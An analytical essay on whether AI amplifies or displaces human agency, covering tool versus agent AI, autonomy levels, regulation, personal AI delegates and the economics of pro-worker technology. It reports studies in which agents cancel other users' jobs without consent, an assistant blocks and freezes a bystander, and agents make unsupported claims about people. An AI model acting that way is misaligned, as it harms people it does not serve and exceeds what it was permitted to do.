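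Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system that can choose which examples to learn from needs fewer of them, because most examples only repeat what it has already learned. In a simple case, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones, or roughly 1,000 against 10 for an error of one in a thousand. Gwern extends this reasoning to which parts of an input a system examines, how long it works on a problem, and how it designs other AI systems. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, began by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

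There is also a short proof that the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always choose not to act, and it then does the same as a tool.

However, the proof is about performance on a task. It leaves out the harm an agent could do by acting when it shouldn't, and any value people place on deciding for themselves. Gwern also uses "action" so broadly that it includes a model concentrating on one paragraph of a repair manual, which takes no decision away from the technician who reads its answer. Much of the argument therefore gives developers a reason to let AI make choices while it learns and calculates, and they could do that and still sell a product that only gives advice.

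Gwern has a better reply to the Google Maps example. Google presumably tests changes on users to increase user traffic and advertising revenue, and drivers who follow the directions change the congestion that the software then measures. On this view, the whole service behaves somewhat like an agent and the drivers carry out its actions, even though it presents every route as a suggestion.

### What has happened to agents since

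Events have supported the economic argument more clearly than the argument about intelligence. The first highly capable language models learned mainly by predicting text people had already written, which is close to how Gwern describes training a tool. Gwern answers that imitating people is a form of reinforcement learning, and that GPT-3 could play the part of an agent surprisingly well. That is fair, but if learning from a fixed collection of text counts as agency, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the argument about intelligence.

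Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write software and operate computers, and leading models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says developers build agents because users want them, so it makes business sense. The bottleneck that Gwern described has also appeared, for instance at Anthropic, where employees had trouble keeping up with their agents' output.

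AI agents have not replaced AI advisers, and about half of Claude chats were still classified as augmentation in late 2025. The company Mechanize predicts that full automation will win in the long run, but Drago disputes this in *Technocalvinism*.

The most important fact for separability is that the same general models now both advise and act. A model trained to act keeps those skills even when its developer sells it as an adviser.

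### How much work it takes to turn an adviser into an agent

Even an adviser that has never learned to act may be easy to convert. Bengio and colleagues explain how somebody could do it to their own Scientist AI, with a program that repeats three steps:

1. Ask the system what an agent would do next to achieve a goal.
2. Use other software to carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the next question.

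The combined system would pursue a goal even though the Scientist AI within it would still have none. As a defence, Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scientist AI also estimate the probability of harm from each question or answer, and withhold the answer if the probability is too high. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements. Withholding harmful answers would protect human agency only if the designers counted the loss of agency as a harm. A safeguard designed to stop weapons and cyberattacks would probably allow a plan to automate an insurance company's claims department.

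Writing such a program is easy, but making it work well is harder. Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a similar loop, was notorious for getting stuck. Similar loops became much more useful as models improved, which suggests that most of the difficulty is in choosing what to do next. If so, the better a model is at advising people, the easier it is to turn into an agent that acts on its own.

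*Tools want to become agents* describes a stranger way for a tool AI to become an agent. Someone asks the AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person would still have to accept the plan, but they might be persuaded if the AI's earlier advice had been good.

General advisers also do poorly on the progress test. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as planners would accelerate agents once somebody built them. This seems right, because agents and good advisers both need to understand a situation and foresee the results of actions. Developers could hold back some work that mainly helps agents, such as training in computer use, but they couldn't improve general advice without also improving what an agent could do with it.

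Access may be a bigger obstacle than programming to turning an adviser into an agent. A company that runs an adviser on its own servers can limit automated queries or ban customers who build agents with it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't enforce either rule.

### Autonomy as a design choice

If converting an adviser takes so little, autonomy may be better understood as a choice developers make. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper illustrates five levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at every level.

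| Level | The user's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide up the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for the user's preferences and feedback along the way |
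| 4 | Approver | The agent interrupts only when it can't continue alone, for example to get a password or approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

However, a level is only a rough guide to who is in control. At level 4, someone who has stopped paying attention may approve everything, a problem Feng and colleagues leave open. They also point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval poses similar risks to an agent that needs no approval.

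Capability still limits which levels of autonomy make sense. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets a maximum level of autonomy for each of five levels of capability, but holds that capability should inform, not determine, how much autonomy an agent gets. An organisation could therefore give a very capable agent little autonomy.

It is harder to measure autonomy and capability separately. Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent first alone, then with a user who only approves or rejects its actions, then with a user who does progressively more, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least user involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's autonomy level.

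This test would still mix an agent's design with its ability. One agent might need a user because its developer made it wait for approval, and another because it kept making mistakes. A better model could move the second agent from level 3 to level 5 without anyone having decided to give it more autonomy. Engineers also have little guidance on how to build for a particular level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) found no systematic account of methods for doing this, either in the work of Feng and colleagues or in related research.

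### High automation with high human control

A single scale of autonomy can also suggest that people always lose control when a machine does more. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, traces this assumption to a widely used ten-level scale from 1978. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman replaces the scale with separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. For instance, a surgical robot automates fine movements so that the surgeon can make more precise incisions.

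Some devices belong elsewhere on the chart. An airbag needs high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time. Playing the piano calls for the opposite, because the player wants to develop the skill. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing didn't mention it in the manual or train pilots to switch to manual override. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to intervene.

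Shneiderman argues convincingly that automation doesn't have to reduce the user's control, but the user is often not the person whose agency is at stake. Lifts are among his examples of automated devices that people feel they control. A passenger chooses the floor and has at least as much control as when an operator worked the lever, but the operators lost their jobs almost everywhere.

People may also keep high control over a particular task only temporarily. Shneiderman expects computers to take over more of a task as its conditions become standardised, as they are in a lift shaft. He thinks combining high human control with high automation is most necessary for complex, poorly understood work. If AI makes more kinds of work predictable, this combination may have a clear advantage in fewer tasks.

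### What narrowness protects

Lack of generality is a more durable difference than lack of autonomy. No short program could turn a model that predicts storms into one that can do legal work. An inspector could tell the storm model from a general agent by its inputs and outputs, and most improvements to it would do little for AI in other fields. A narrow system can therefore pass all three tests of separability from a general agent. But it can still replace people in one occupation.

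Translation is Drexler's example of a safe service, but *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (Moorkens, Way and Lankford, 2025) describes platforms that impose poorly paid "post-editing" work on translators, who correct a machine's output, often in repetitive fragments. The paper cites anecdotal reports of translators leaving the industry, but also describes continuing demand for high-quality translators and healthy employment in technology-related roles. The same technology helps more than one billion users of Google Translate's Android app communicate.

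Moorkens and colleagues attribute translators' dislike of post-editing less to machine translation than to how companies integrate it into translators' work. A translator who could choose when to use the software and discard its drafts would have a very different job from one who has to post-edit. A narrow translation system can't take over accountancy, but its narrowness doesn't determine which of these jobs a translator gets.

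Google DeepMind's hurricane model has so far helped expert forecasters. As AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, and forecasters consult it but still make the final decision.

Two imagined changes suggest that the forecasters stay in charge more because of the center's rules than because the model is narrow. If the center began publishing the model's output automatically, the forecasters would no longer decide what to issue, even though the model would be as narrow as before. They would still decide if the center switched to a general model but kept requiring them to issue the forecast.

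The model's limited ability doesn't protect the forecasters either. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that, through 6 September of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and about matched them on storm strength. If that pattern lasts, forecasters will need increasingly good reasons to override the model on a storm's path, and their control over that part of the job could become a formality.

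Narrowness does more to protect the people who use the forecast. The decision about whom to evacuate depends on roads, hospitals and how much risk a community will accept, as well as on the storm's predicted path and strength. An official who wanted to automate that decision would need a different system. A more accurate forecast seems a clear gain in agency for officials and residents, since it gives them more time to act.

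The center also has time for human judgement, because it normally issues full forecasts every six hours and a few minutes' delay matters little. Gwern's argument about delay is much weaker here than in high-frequency trading, where the same delay would make the system useless.

### Drawing the line by rule

Governments could try to make general AI narrow in practice by restricting where people use it. Daron Acemoglu, who co-proposed the three aircraft tools, suggested something like this in a Twitter debate in October 2026. Gans (2026) summarises his remedy as "walls on use" in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Governments or companies would confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a human-made pathogen than a tool for everyone.

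Gans, also an economist, objects that this would prevent most experimentation and leave the rest to a few. He thinks that under such a rule most people would never have used AI and start-ups would have had no chance, including a teaching-assistant start-up in which he has an interest. He would rather deal with problems after they appear, much as societies deal with people's flaws.

Gans is probably right that nobody could have listed the useful domains in advance. But his alternative works best when harm is visible and reversible, and gradual disempowerment might be neither.

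Acemoglu's walls would not necessarily prevent that either, because the domains where AI is safe are not always the ones where it amplifies human agency. A regulator could reasonably call customer service a safe domain, since mistakes there are rarely fatal, and AI could then displace most of the people who work in it. Medicine is much more dangerous, yet an AI diagnostic adviser might greatly extend what a nurse can do.

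Another kind of rule would apply to particular products. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and certifies the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent was given a new tool or used in a different setting, because either can change how it behaves. No one would have to decide whether the underlying model amplifies or displaces human agency, which is an advantage if one model can do either. But an employer could buy an agent certified for level 3 and still dismiss most of the people it used to consult.

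The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would ban AI systems based on their own characteristics. The ban would cover superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law. The magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), that the ban would cover AI people already use.

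Any list of traits would have a version of this problem. A law prohibiting systems that can plan and carry out long tasks without supervision would cover the models behind today's coding agents, and those models also answer questions and teach. If the law applied only to abilities that no current system has, it would not affect existing forms of displacement. Legislators could try to regulate the scaffold and its permissions separately from the model, but they would need to monitor how customers set up their products.

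In November 2026 Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This would target an activity instead of a broad set of traits. But developers already use AI for much of the work of building new models, so a law would still have to specify how much human direction is enough. The ban could slow the arrival of more capable systems, but it would not stop a company from replacing its translators with existing software.

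## Can AI amplify one person's agency without displacing another's?

The manager of an eight-person customer service team replaces the team with AI agents. The manager can serve many more customers, change the tone of every reply in an afternoon and offer service at night without hiring anyone. The eight employees no longer have any say in how the company treats its customers. Customers can get answers at night, though they may struggle to reach anyone who can make an exception for them. The same deployment amplifies the manager's agency, displaces the employees' agency, and partly amplifies and partly displaces the customers' agency.

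This suggests an argument against separability that doesn't depend on how easily someone can retrain or reprogram a model. Agency always belongs to somebody, so whether a system amplifies or displaces it depends on whose agency is meant, just as whether a town is nearby depends on what it should be near. A complete answer would have to name a person, the decisions in question and what would have happened without the system.

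The argument is sound, but it proves less than it may seem to. Chocolate is a treat for people but poisons dogs, and a chemist can measure the theobromine responsible. Similarly, an AI system could have features that make it harm others while helping its user, and a developer might be able to remove them. Much therefore depends on whether the harm comes from the system's design or from the situation in which it is used.

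### An assistant that frees one person and traps another

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built simple simulations of this problem. Each puts a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The two people aren't competing, since each earns a reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on the same goal square at once. The assistant doesn't know where either person wants to go. It learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, the measure of control over one's surroundings that Du and colleagues used for a single person.

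In the first grid, the user starts in a corner behind a box, and the bystander has to leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to push the box in a direction that frees the user and blocks the hallway, and it never pulls the box back. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box.

The bystander was also worse off when the researchers replaced empowerment with simpler measures, such as the number of squares the user could reach. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to do this increasingly often during training, although its objective did not include the bystander.

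To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them (96%). In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. This high rate comes from variations on one map that the researchers had designed to contain a bottleneck, and they acknowledge that the problem doesn't occur in every layout.

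They also give a condition under which the bystander must end up worse off. Suppose the trained assistant makes η more moves that benefit the user at the bystander's expense than some reference assistant would, and each costs the bystander at least δ. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander loses overall if

ηδ > ε

For example, if the assistant blocks the hallway two extra times, and each blockage reduces the bystander's empowerment by 0.5 bits, only gains of at least 1 bit elsewhere could offset the loss. This is little more than arithmetic, but it draws attention to shared bottlenecks that an assistant can close.

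The most effective remedy was to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached the goal less often than with an assistant that served only them. The remedy may also be hard to extend to a hospital or an office, because the assistant would have to know what each of many bystanders can do.

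### A programmer who works in more languages

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that delegating whole tasks can extend what an individual produces. Claude Code marks its contributions with a co-author line, so the researchers could date each developer's first public use of it on the code-sharing site GitHub. They followed 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and compared those who had started using Claude Code with those who would start later. They used the files each developer changed to identify the programming languages that developer worked in.

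In the month of adoption, the average number of languages rose by 2.5, from a base of 0.9. The increase was 1.2 a month later and 0.7 the month after that, before fading towards zero in the second half of the first year. Developers also started using about 1.2 languages that were absent from their earlier public record, compared with the usual 0.3 a month. Specialists who had worked in few languages started two to three times as many new ones as similarly active generalists.

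Quispe and Xu describe this as a wider "production frontier", not a wider range of skills. A Python programmer who publishes a Rust program with Claude's help may not have learned to write Rust. In their model, delegation has no value for someone who can't specify a task and check the result. About two-thirds of the increase in languages used remained when they excluded all work co-authored by Claude. This suggests that many developers also worked on the unfamiliar code themselves, though some of that work may have involved AI that left no trace.

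The study can't establish that Claude Code caused the increase. Someone may install Claude Code because they have already decided to write a Rust program, in which case the project led them to both the tool and the language. The averages also count months without public activity as zero, so part of the increase may come from people returning to public programming. Among developers who had been active in at least half of the earlier months, the increase in new languages was 0.7 instead of 1.2.

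An even larger gap is that Quispe and Xu tracked only the adopters' own contributions, not the effects on other people. If the Python programmer would otherwise have dropped the idea, the Rust program is a gain that took no one's role. If the programmer would have recruited a Rust specialist, that specialist has lost some work and some influence over the program. The two cases would look the same in the data. Quispe and Xu also did not measure how much time other people spent reviewing the new code.

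An earlier tool, GitHub Copilot, did affect reviewers. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects after Copilot's preview in June 2021. They compared work in the programming languages Copilot officially supported with work in other languages. The least active contributors proposed 17.7% more changes. The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, and their own contributions fell by 19%.

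These core developers kept the final say over what went into their projects, but they had less time to build what they thought the projects needed. Reviewers' time is a bottleneck, like the hallway, and contributors with AI can fill it without meaning any harm. Xu and colleagues mention the open-source project cURL, which ended its rewards for reporting security flaws in January 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Careful researchers lost a paid way to contribute because AI had made it easy for others to send poor reports.

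Today's agents could have a larger or smaller effect than Copilot did in 2021, when it only suggested code. They can produce far more code for others to check, but the code is also better. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of 6,819 accepted contributions written by agents, found that core developers reviewed such work more deeply, while less central developers tended to accept it even when it hadn't been fully verified. So even with more capable tools, the person who gains from an agent's work may not be the one who checks it.

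### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow's distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs applies the relational argument to a single worker. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* compares two freelance writers. One wrote a summer reading guide, published by Hearst, that recommended books a chatbot had made up. The writer produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, which Doctorow thinks would once have taken dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. In the time available, nobody could have written it all without AI or checked it properly, but the writer's name was on it when the mistakes came out.

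The other writer was Doctorow, who wanted to quote a remark from a podcast but couldn't remember which one. He used Whisper, an open speech-to-text model, to transcribe 30 hours of audio on his own laptop. He then searched the transcripts, found the remark and checked it against the recording.

Doctorow was a centaur because he decided when to use the AI and could ignore it when it didn't help. The other writer was a reverse centaur, a person who serves as the machine's assistant. Someone else set the workload, and part of the job was to take the blame, a role Doctorow calls an "accountability sink", using Dan Davies's phrase. Being liable for work without having time to check it is perhaps the clearest sign of a reverse centaur, because the person is responsible for decisions they never had a real chance to make.

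The two writers used different software, so the comparison doesn't prove that one tool can play both roles. Doctorow's other examples show this better. A commuter and a delivery rider with an impossible quota can ride the same bicycle. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), Doctorow says that a radiologist should study an X-ray for as long as before, then see whether the AI agrees and look again if it doesn't. This would make radiology more accurate and more expensive. But a hospital could instead use the same software to have fewer radiologists read more X-rays, which is how Doctorow says sellers pitch it.

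Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, objects that Doctorow treats AI as little more than auto-complete and expects the lost jobs to return when the investment bubble bursts. Miessler seems right about AI's abilities, as today's coding agents show. But the distinction between centaurs and reverse centaurs doesn't depend on AI being bad at its job. With better AI, the reverse centaur would take the blame for fewer mistakes, but the employer would also have less reason to keep a person in the role.

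A bigger weakness is that freely choosing a tool doesn't always leave a person free to stop using it. A freelance writer and all their competitors may choose to start using AI. If clients then cut rates because the work takes less time, the writer can no longer afford to stop. Doctorow's two categories also leave out people who never use the AI, such as the customer service team whose manager replaced them with agents. The manager is a centaur by any reasonable reading, because they chose the agents, direct them and can discard them.

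### One agent each, or one for everyone?

If AI extends the reach of whoever controls it, one possible solution is to give everyone their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this arrangement with up to five leading models in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several simulated users needed something from a shared resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The study compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with the separate agents able to message each other.

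| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a release deadline | Value of the code added, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

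The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings, in which one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. In almost every team, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time.

Some agents failed to represent their users because they never acted. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Other agents overstepped. Those built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

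Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group completed more valuable work, even though some users had their jobs cancelled without being asked. A group's score is therefore a poor measure of its members' agency, and the single agent's better results don't show that it left people with more control. Somebody has to set that agent's priorities, and if a head of department does, a junior researcher's job may never run.

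The gap also isn't inherent in having separate agents. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. For the group orders, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded when a rule blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

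These fixes require someone with authority over the shared platform, and the researchers warn that people can't count on there being one wherever their agents meet. The experiments also didn't include real people acting for themselves, so they don't show whether anyone would have done better without an agent.

Agents can also get in each other's way by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a set of eight jobs. Groups built on the model Sol completed 6 jobs on average, which rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different private number. Giving all nine the same number lowered the average to 5.12. Private numbers didn't help every model, but the result suggests that if millions of people rely on agents built on a few models, their agents might all apply for the same flat.

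### Delegates that act in a person's place

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates as a way to preserve human influence. Drago proposes in more detail that each person have a copy of a powerful model, trained on their data and aligned to them alone. It would advise them on important decisions and compete for work on their behalf. Drago thinks it could do some tasks better than a standard model because it would have local and unwritten knowledge that the standard model lacks. Only the user would control it, so the user would keep benefiting from what it earned. Drago has a commercial interest in the idea because his company, Workshop Labs, is building this technology.

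In Murray and colleagues' scheme, such a delegate would often count as "automating", because it would choose both what to do and how. But people have long extended their influence through others who act for them. A client may understand little of what a lawyer does in court and still affect the outcome far more than they could alone. The influence remains the client's because the lawyer pursues the client's aims and explains the important choices, and the client can dismiss the lawyer. We could reasonably require an AI delegate to meet similar conditions.

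| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The delegate pursues the person's aims, even when its provider would prefer something else | Compare its decisions with those the person makes after careful thought |
| Understanding | The person can find out what it did and grasps the choices that matter | Ask the person to explain a recent decision and the main alternative |
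| Revocability | The person can overrule or dismiss it without losing much else | Switch it off for a week and see what the person can still do |

Current agents don't reliably meet the first condition. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, Opus 5 agents made claims about people that their information didn't support in 58% of team runs. Opus 5 also judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Even a more accurate delegate, if trained on someone's past choices, could keep steering them towards safe jobs after they had begun to want a riskier one.

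Revocability may be the hardest condition to maintain. Suppose every applicant for a flat has an AI delegate that replies to the landlord within seconds. None of them gains an advantage over the others, and although they all still have the right to dismiss their delegates, anyone who does will probably lose the flat. Having a delegate amplifies a person's agency compared with being the only applicant without one, but it may add nothing compared with the time before anyone had one.

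Wealthier people could also buy better delegates, and a company that hosts a delegate could change whose interests the delegate serves. Drago proposes countering concentrated power by spreading AI capabilities widely, including through cheap models that people run on hardware they control. This would help with both problems, though some people would still have better hardware than others.

Even a perfectly faithful delegate could harm other people. The assistant in the hallway left the box where it was because it served only its user. All three conditions in the table protect the person the delegate represents, so a fourth would have to limit what the delegate may do to everyone else, much as lawyers must not lie to a court for their clients. Drago, crediting Seb Krier, suggests that personal agents could be the key to coordination among large numbers of people. The experiments by Paliskara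 and colleagues give this some support where a platform sets good rules, but count against it where nobody does.

### Whose agency, and over what?

AI can amplify one person's agency without displacing another's. Doctorow would presumably never have paid someone to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts to find one remark, so nobody seems to have lost anything when Whisper did it. The bystander in the hallway did lose something, but the assistant could have avoided this without making the user worse off. In cases like these, a better design can help one person without harming another.

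The customer service team is a harder case, because the manager and the employees can't both have the final say over the same replies. The manager could have kept the team and given them the AI agents, but that would have been a different staffing decision using the same kind of AI. When people compete for one role or decision, no design can amplify everyone's agency over it.

Because of these relational effects, AI systems can't be sorted into amplifying and displacing ones without saying whose agency is at stake, but narrower claims are still possible. An inspector could test whether a product returns decisions to its user, and could sometimes test how it affects a bystander, as Yang and colleagues did in simulation, but couldn't tell from the product whether an employer will use it in place of staff. The progress and conversion tests are harder to pass when one person's gain and another's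 loss depend on the same ability. When AI agents answer customers better, they become more useful to the manager, and the team becomes easier to replace. Moving an agent from an employee's control to the manager's may require only a change of account settings.

Identifying the people affected also doesn't settle how much weight each should get. Yang and colleagues added the user's empowerment to the bystander's, giving them equal weight, and the user did worse as a result. They leave open whether an assistant should accept a worse result for the user. The answer depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve, and can't be determined by examining the assistant alone.

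## Is helping or replacing workers a property of AI or of the economy?

What happens to workers when a company adopts AI depends partly on how much more service customers want. A manager who replaces a customer service team with AI agents might hire people again if cheaper service brings in many customers with unusual problems. Another manager might buy the same agents to help the team, then dismiss half of it because the rest can answer every call. Some economists conclude that helping or replacing workers is not a property of the AI at all.

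### Work as a bundle of tasks

Most of this debate relies on the task model of work, which *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews. In this model, each industry's output requires a set of tasks, and firms assign each one to workers with particular skills or to machines, depending on which has the advantage. Wiring an office building, for instance, includes planning the cable routes, pulling and stripping the cable, and testing the result. A new technology can make workers or machines better at their existing tasks, move a task from workers to machines, or create a task that nobody did before.

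A task pays well only if it needs scarce expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult can learn the first job in a few days, while the second takes years of study and apprenticeship.

The economists add one category to the usual four, for technologies that let less expert people do an expert's task. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

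| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Clearly pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall | No |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Could rise or fall | No |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once required a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for existing experts | No |
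| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks need people to plan and maintain them | Rises | Yes |

A better tool for electricians doesn't count as pro-worker because it may lower their earnings. If they can wire twice as many offices in a day, the price of wiring may fall by more than half. Automation also changes how an industry's income is divided. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that it always lowers labour's share, because machines take over some of the tasks. In American manufacturing, labour's share fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016.

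Technology that creates new tasks for workers raises labour's share of income and makes new kinds of expertise valuable. The effect is large over decades, since more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Even so, "unambiguously" seems too strong. By the economists' own account, Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. These jobs paid poorly because almost anyone could learn them, and the economists describe them as closer to more work than to new work. New tasks can also reduce the work available to other people. Cars created jobs for mechanics but left much less work for people who shod horses. The category is clearly good for workers only if the new tasks require scarce expertise and don't make other people's expertise unnecessary.

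Acemoglu and colleagues also grant that most real technologies fall into several categories. They call the AMT Assistant for aircraft technicians both task-creating and expertise-levelling. They tentatively conclude that a search tool for American patent examiners helps workers. It probably makes examiners' expertise more valuable if it frees them to make deeper comparisons between inventions, but it may just save labour if it only speeds up what they already do.

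### Can expertise be widespread and valuable?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the definition of pro-worker technology contradicts itself. It requires a technology to make workers' expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, as Autor has argued, so a tool that gives more people the same ability should make that ability less valuable.

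Gans compares expertise-levelling technology with education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling ended that advantage, yet he has never heard anyone say it was bad for workers. He also doubts that anyone can classify tools in advance. Acemoglu and his co-authors hope that an AI teaching aid they are helping to develop will make teachers more effective and lead schools to hire more of them. Gans would like that too, but the same aid might let many more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling.

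The conflict isn't a strict contradiction, because demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. Data science barely existed as an occupation before 2008, but by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. The comparison with education is a stronger objection. The economists say only that levelling expertise has losers as well as winners, not that it is bad, but a label that excludes teaching everyone to read is a poor guide to what we should want. This is even clearer for agency than for pay, because a person who learns to read can decide and do more even if literacy no longer earns a higher wage.

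Gans also wants proponents to identify a market failure before they ask governments to promote a kind of technology, as economists did when they showed that the price of fossil fuels left out the cost of pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues offer a candidate. Suppose a firm's surplus is 100, and its workers get 40 of that because the product depends on what they know. A new system reduces the surplus to 90 but makes the workers easy to replace, so they now get only 15. The owners' share rises from 60 to 75, so they adopt the system even though it wastes money overall. These numbers are invented, but the economists cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. This is a real market failure, but it lies in the firm's incentives and does little to help a government recognise pro-worker tools.

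### Fertiliser, cash machines and the iPhone

Tadepalli (2026) turns this into a general objection in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*. Only one half of the definition, expanding workers' capabilities, is a feature of the technology. Whether workers' skills become more valuable depends on how much people buy once the technology has changed prices, and where they spend what they save. Tadepalli argues that the line between automation and augmentation makes sense only if everything else in the economy stays the same.

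Fertiliser makes each farmworker more productive without taking over any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms end up needing fewer workers.

The other two cases come from an essay by David Oks about bank tellers. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks but increased demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone, which nobody designed to imitate bank staff, made mobile banking possible. This reduced the need for branches, and teller jobs then declined. Tadepalli concludes that even an ideal pro-worker AI would make some goods cheaper and others obsolete, and that this would unavoidably reduce demand for some workers.

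Fertiliser is a good counterexample to the idea that tools that help people work also protect their jobs. But it doesn't contradict the five categories, because the economists already call the effects of labour-augmenting technology ambiguous. The cash machine shows that an occupation can grow even as one of its tasks is automated.

The iPhone is a less convincing example. A banking app lets customers make transfers they used to ask a teller to make, though the phone itself automates nothing in a bank. In the task model, the app is an automation technology, while the phone is a general device that also runs maps and games. A general AI model is much like the phone, and the products built on it are much like the apps.

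### One tool, three outcomes

A small calculation shows how much can depend on demand. Suppose 100 people write inspection reports, and their labour is the only cost. A tool halves the labour each report takes. Wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price also halves.

The price elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to a price. If it is constant, the quantity they buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε. Halving the price therefore multiplies the number of reports by 2^ε. Each report needs half as much labour as before, so employment changes by a factor of

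2^ε × ½ = 2^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Reports sold, compared with before | Employment, compared with before | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 0.62 times | 62 |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 141 |

The tool is identical in every row. The result in each row is also the same whether the tool halves the labour by writing half of each report or by making people twice as fast at every step. A study that looked only at the number of jobs therefore couldn't distinguish automation from augmentation here.

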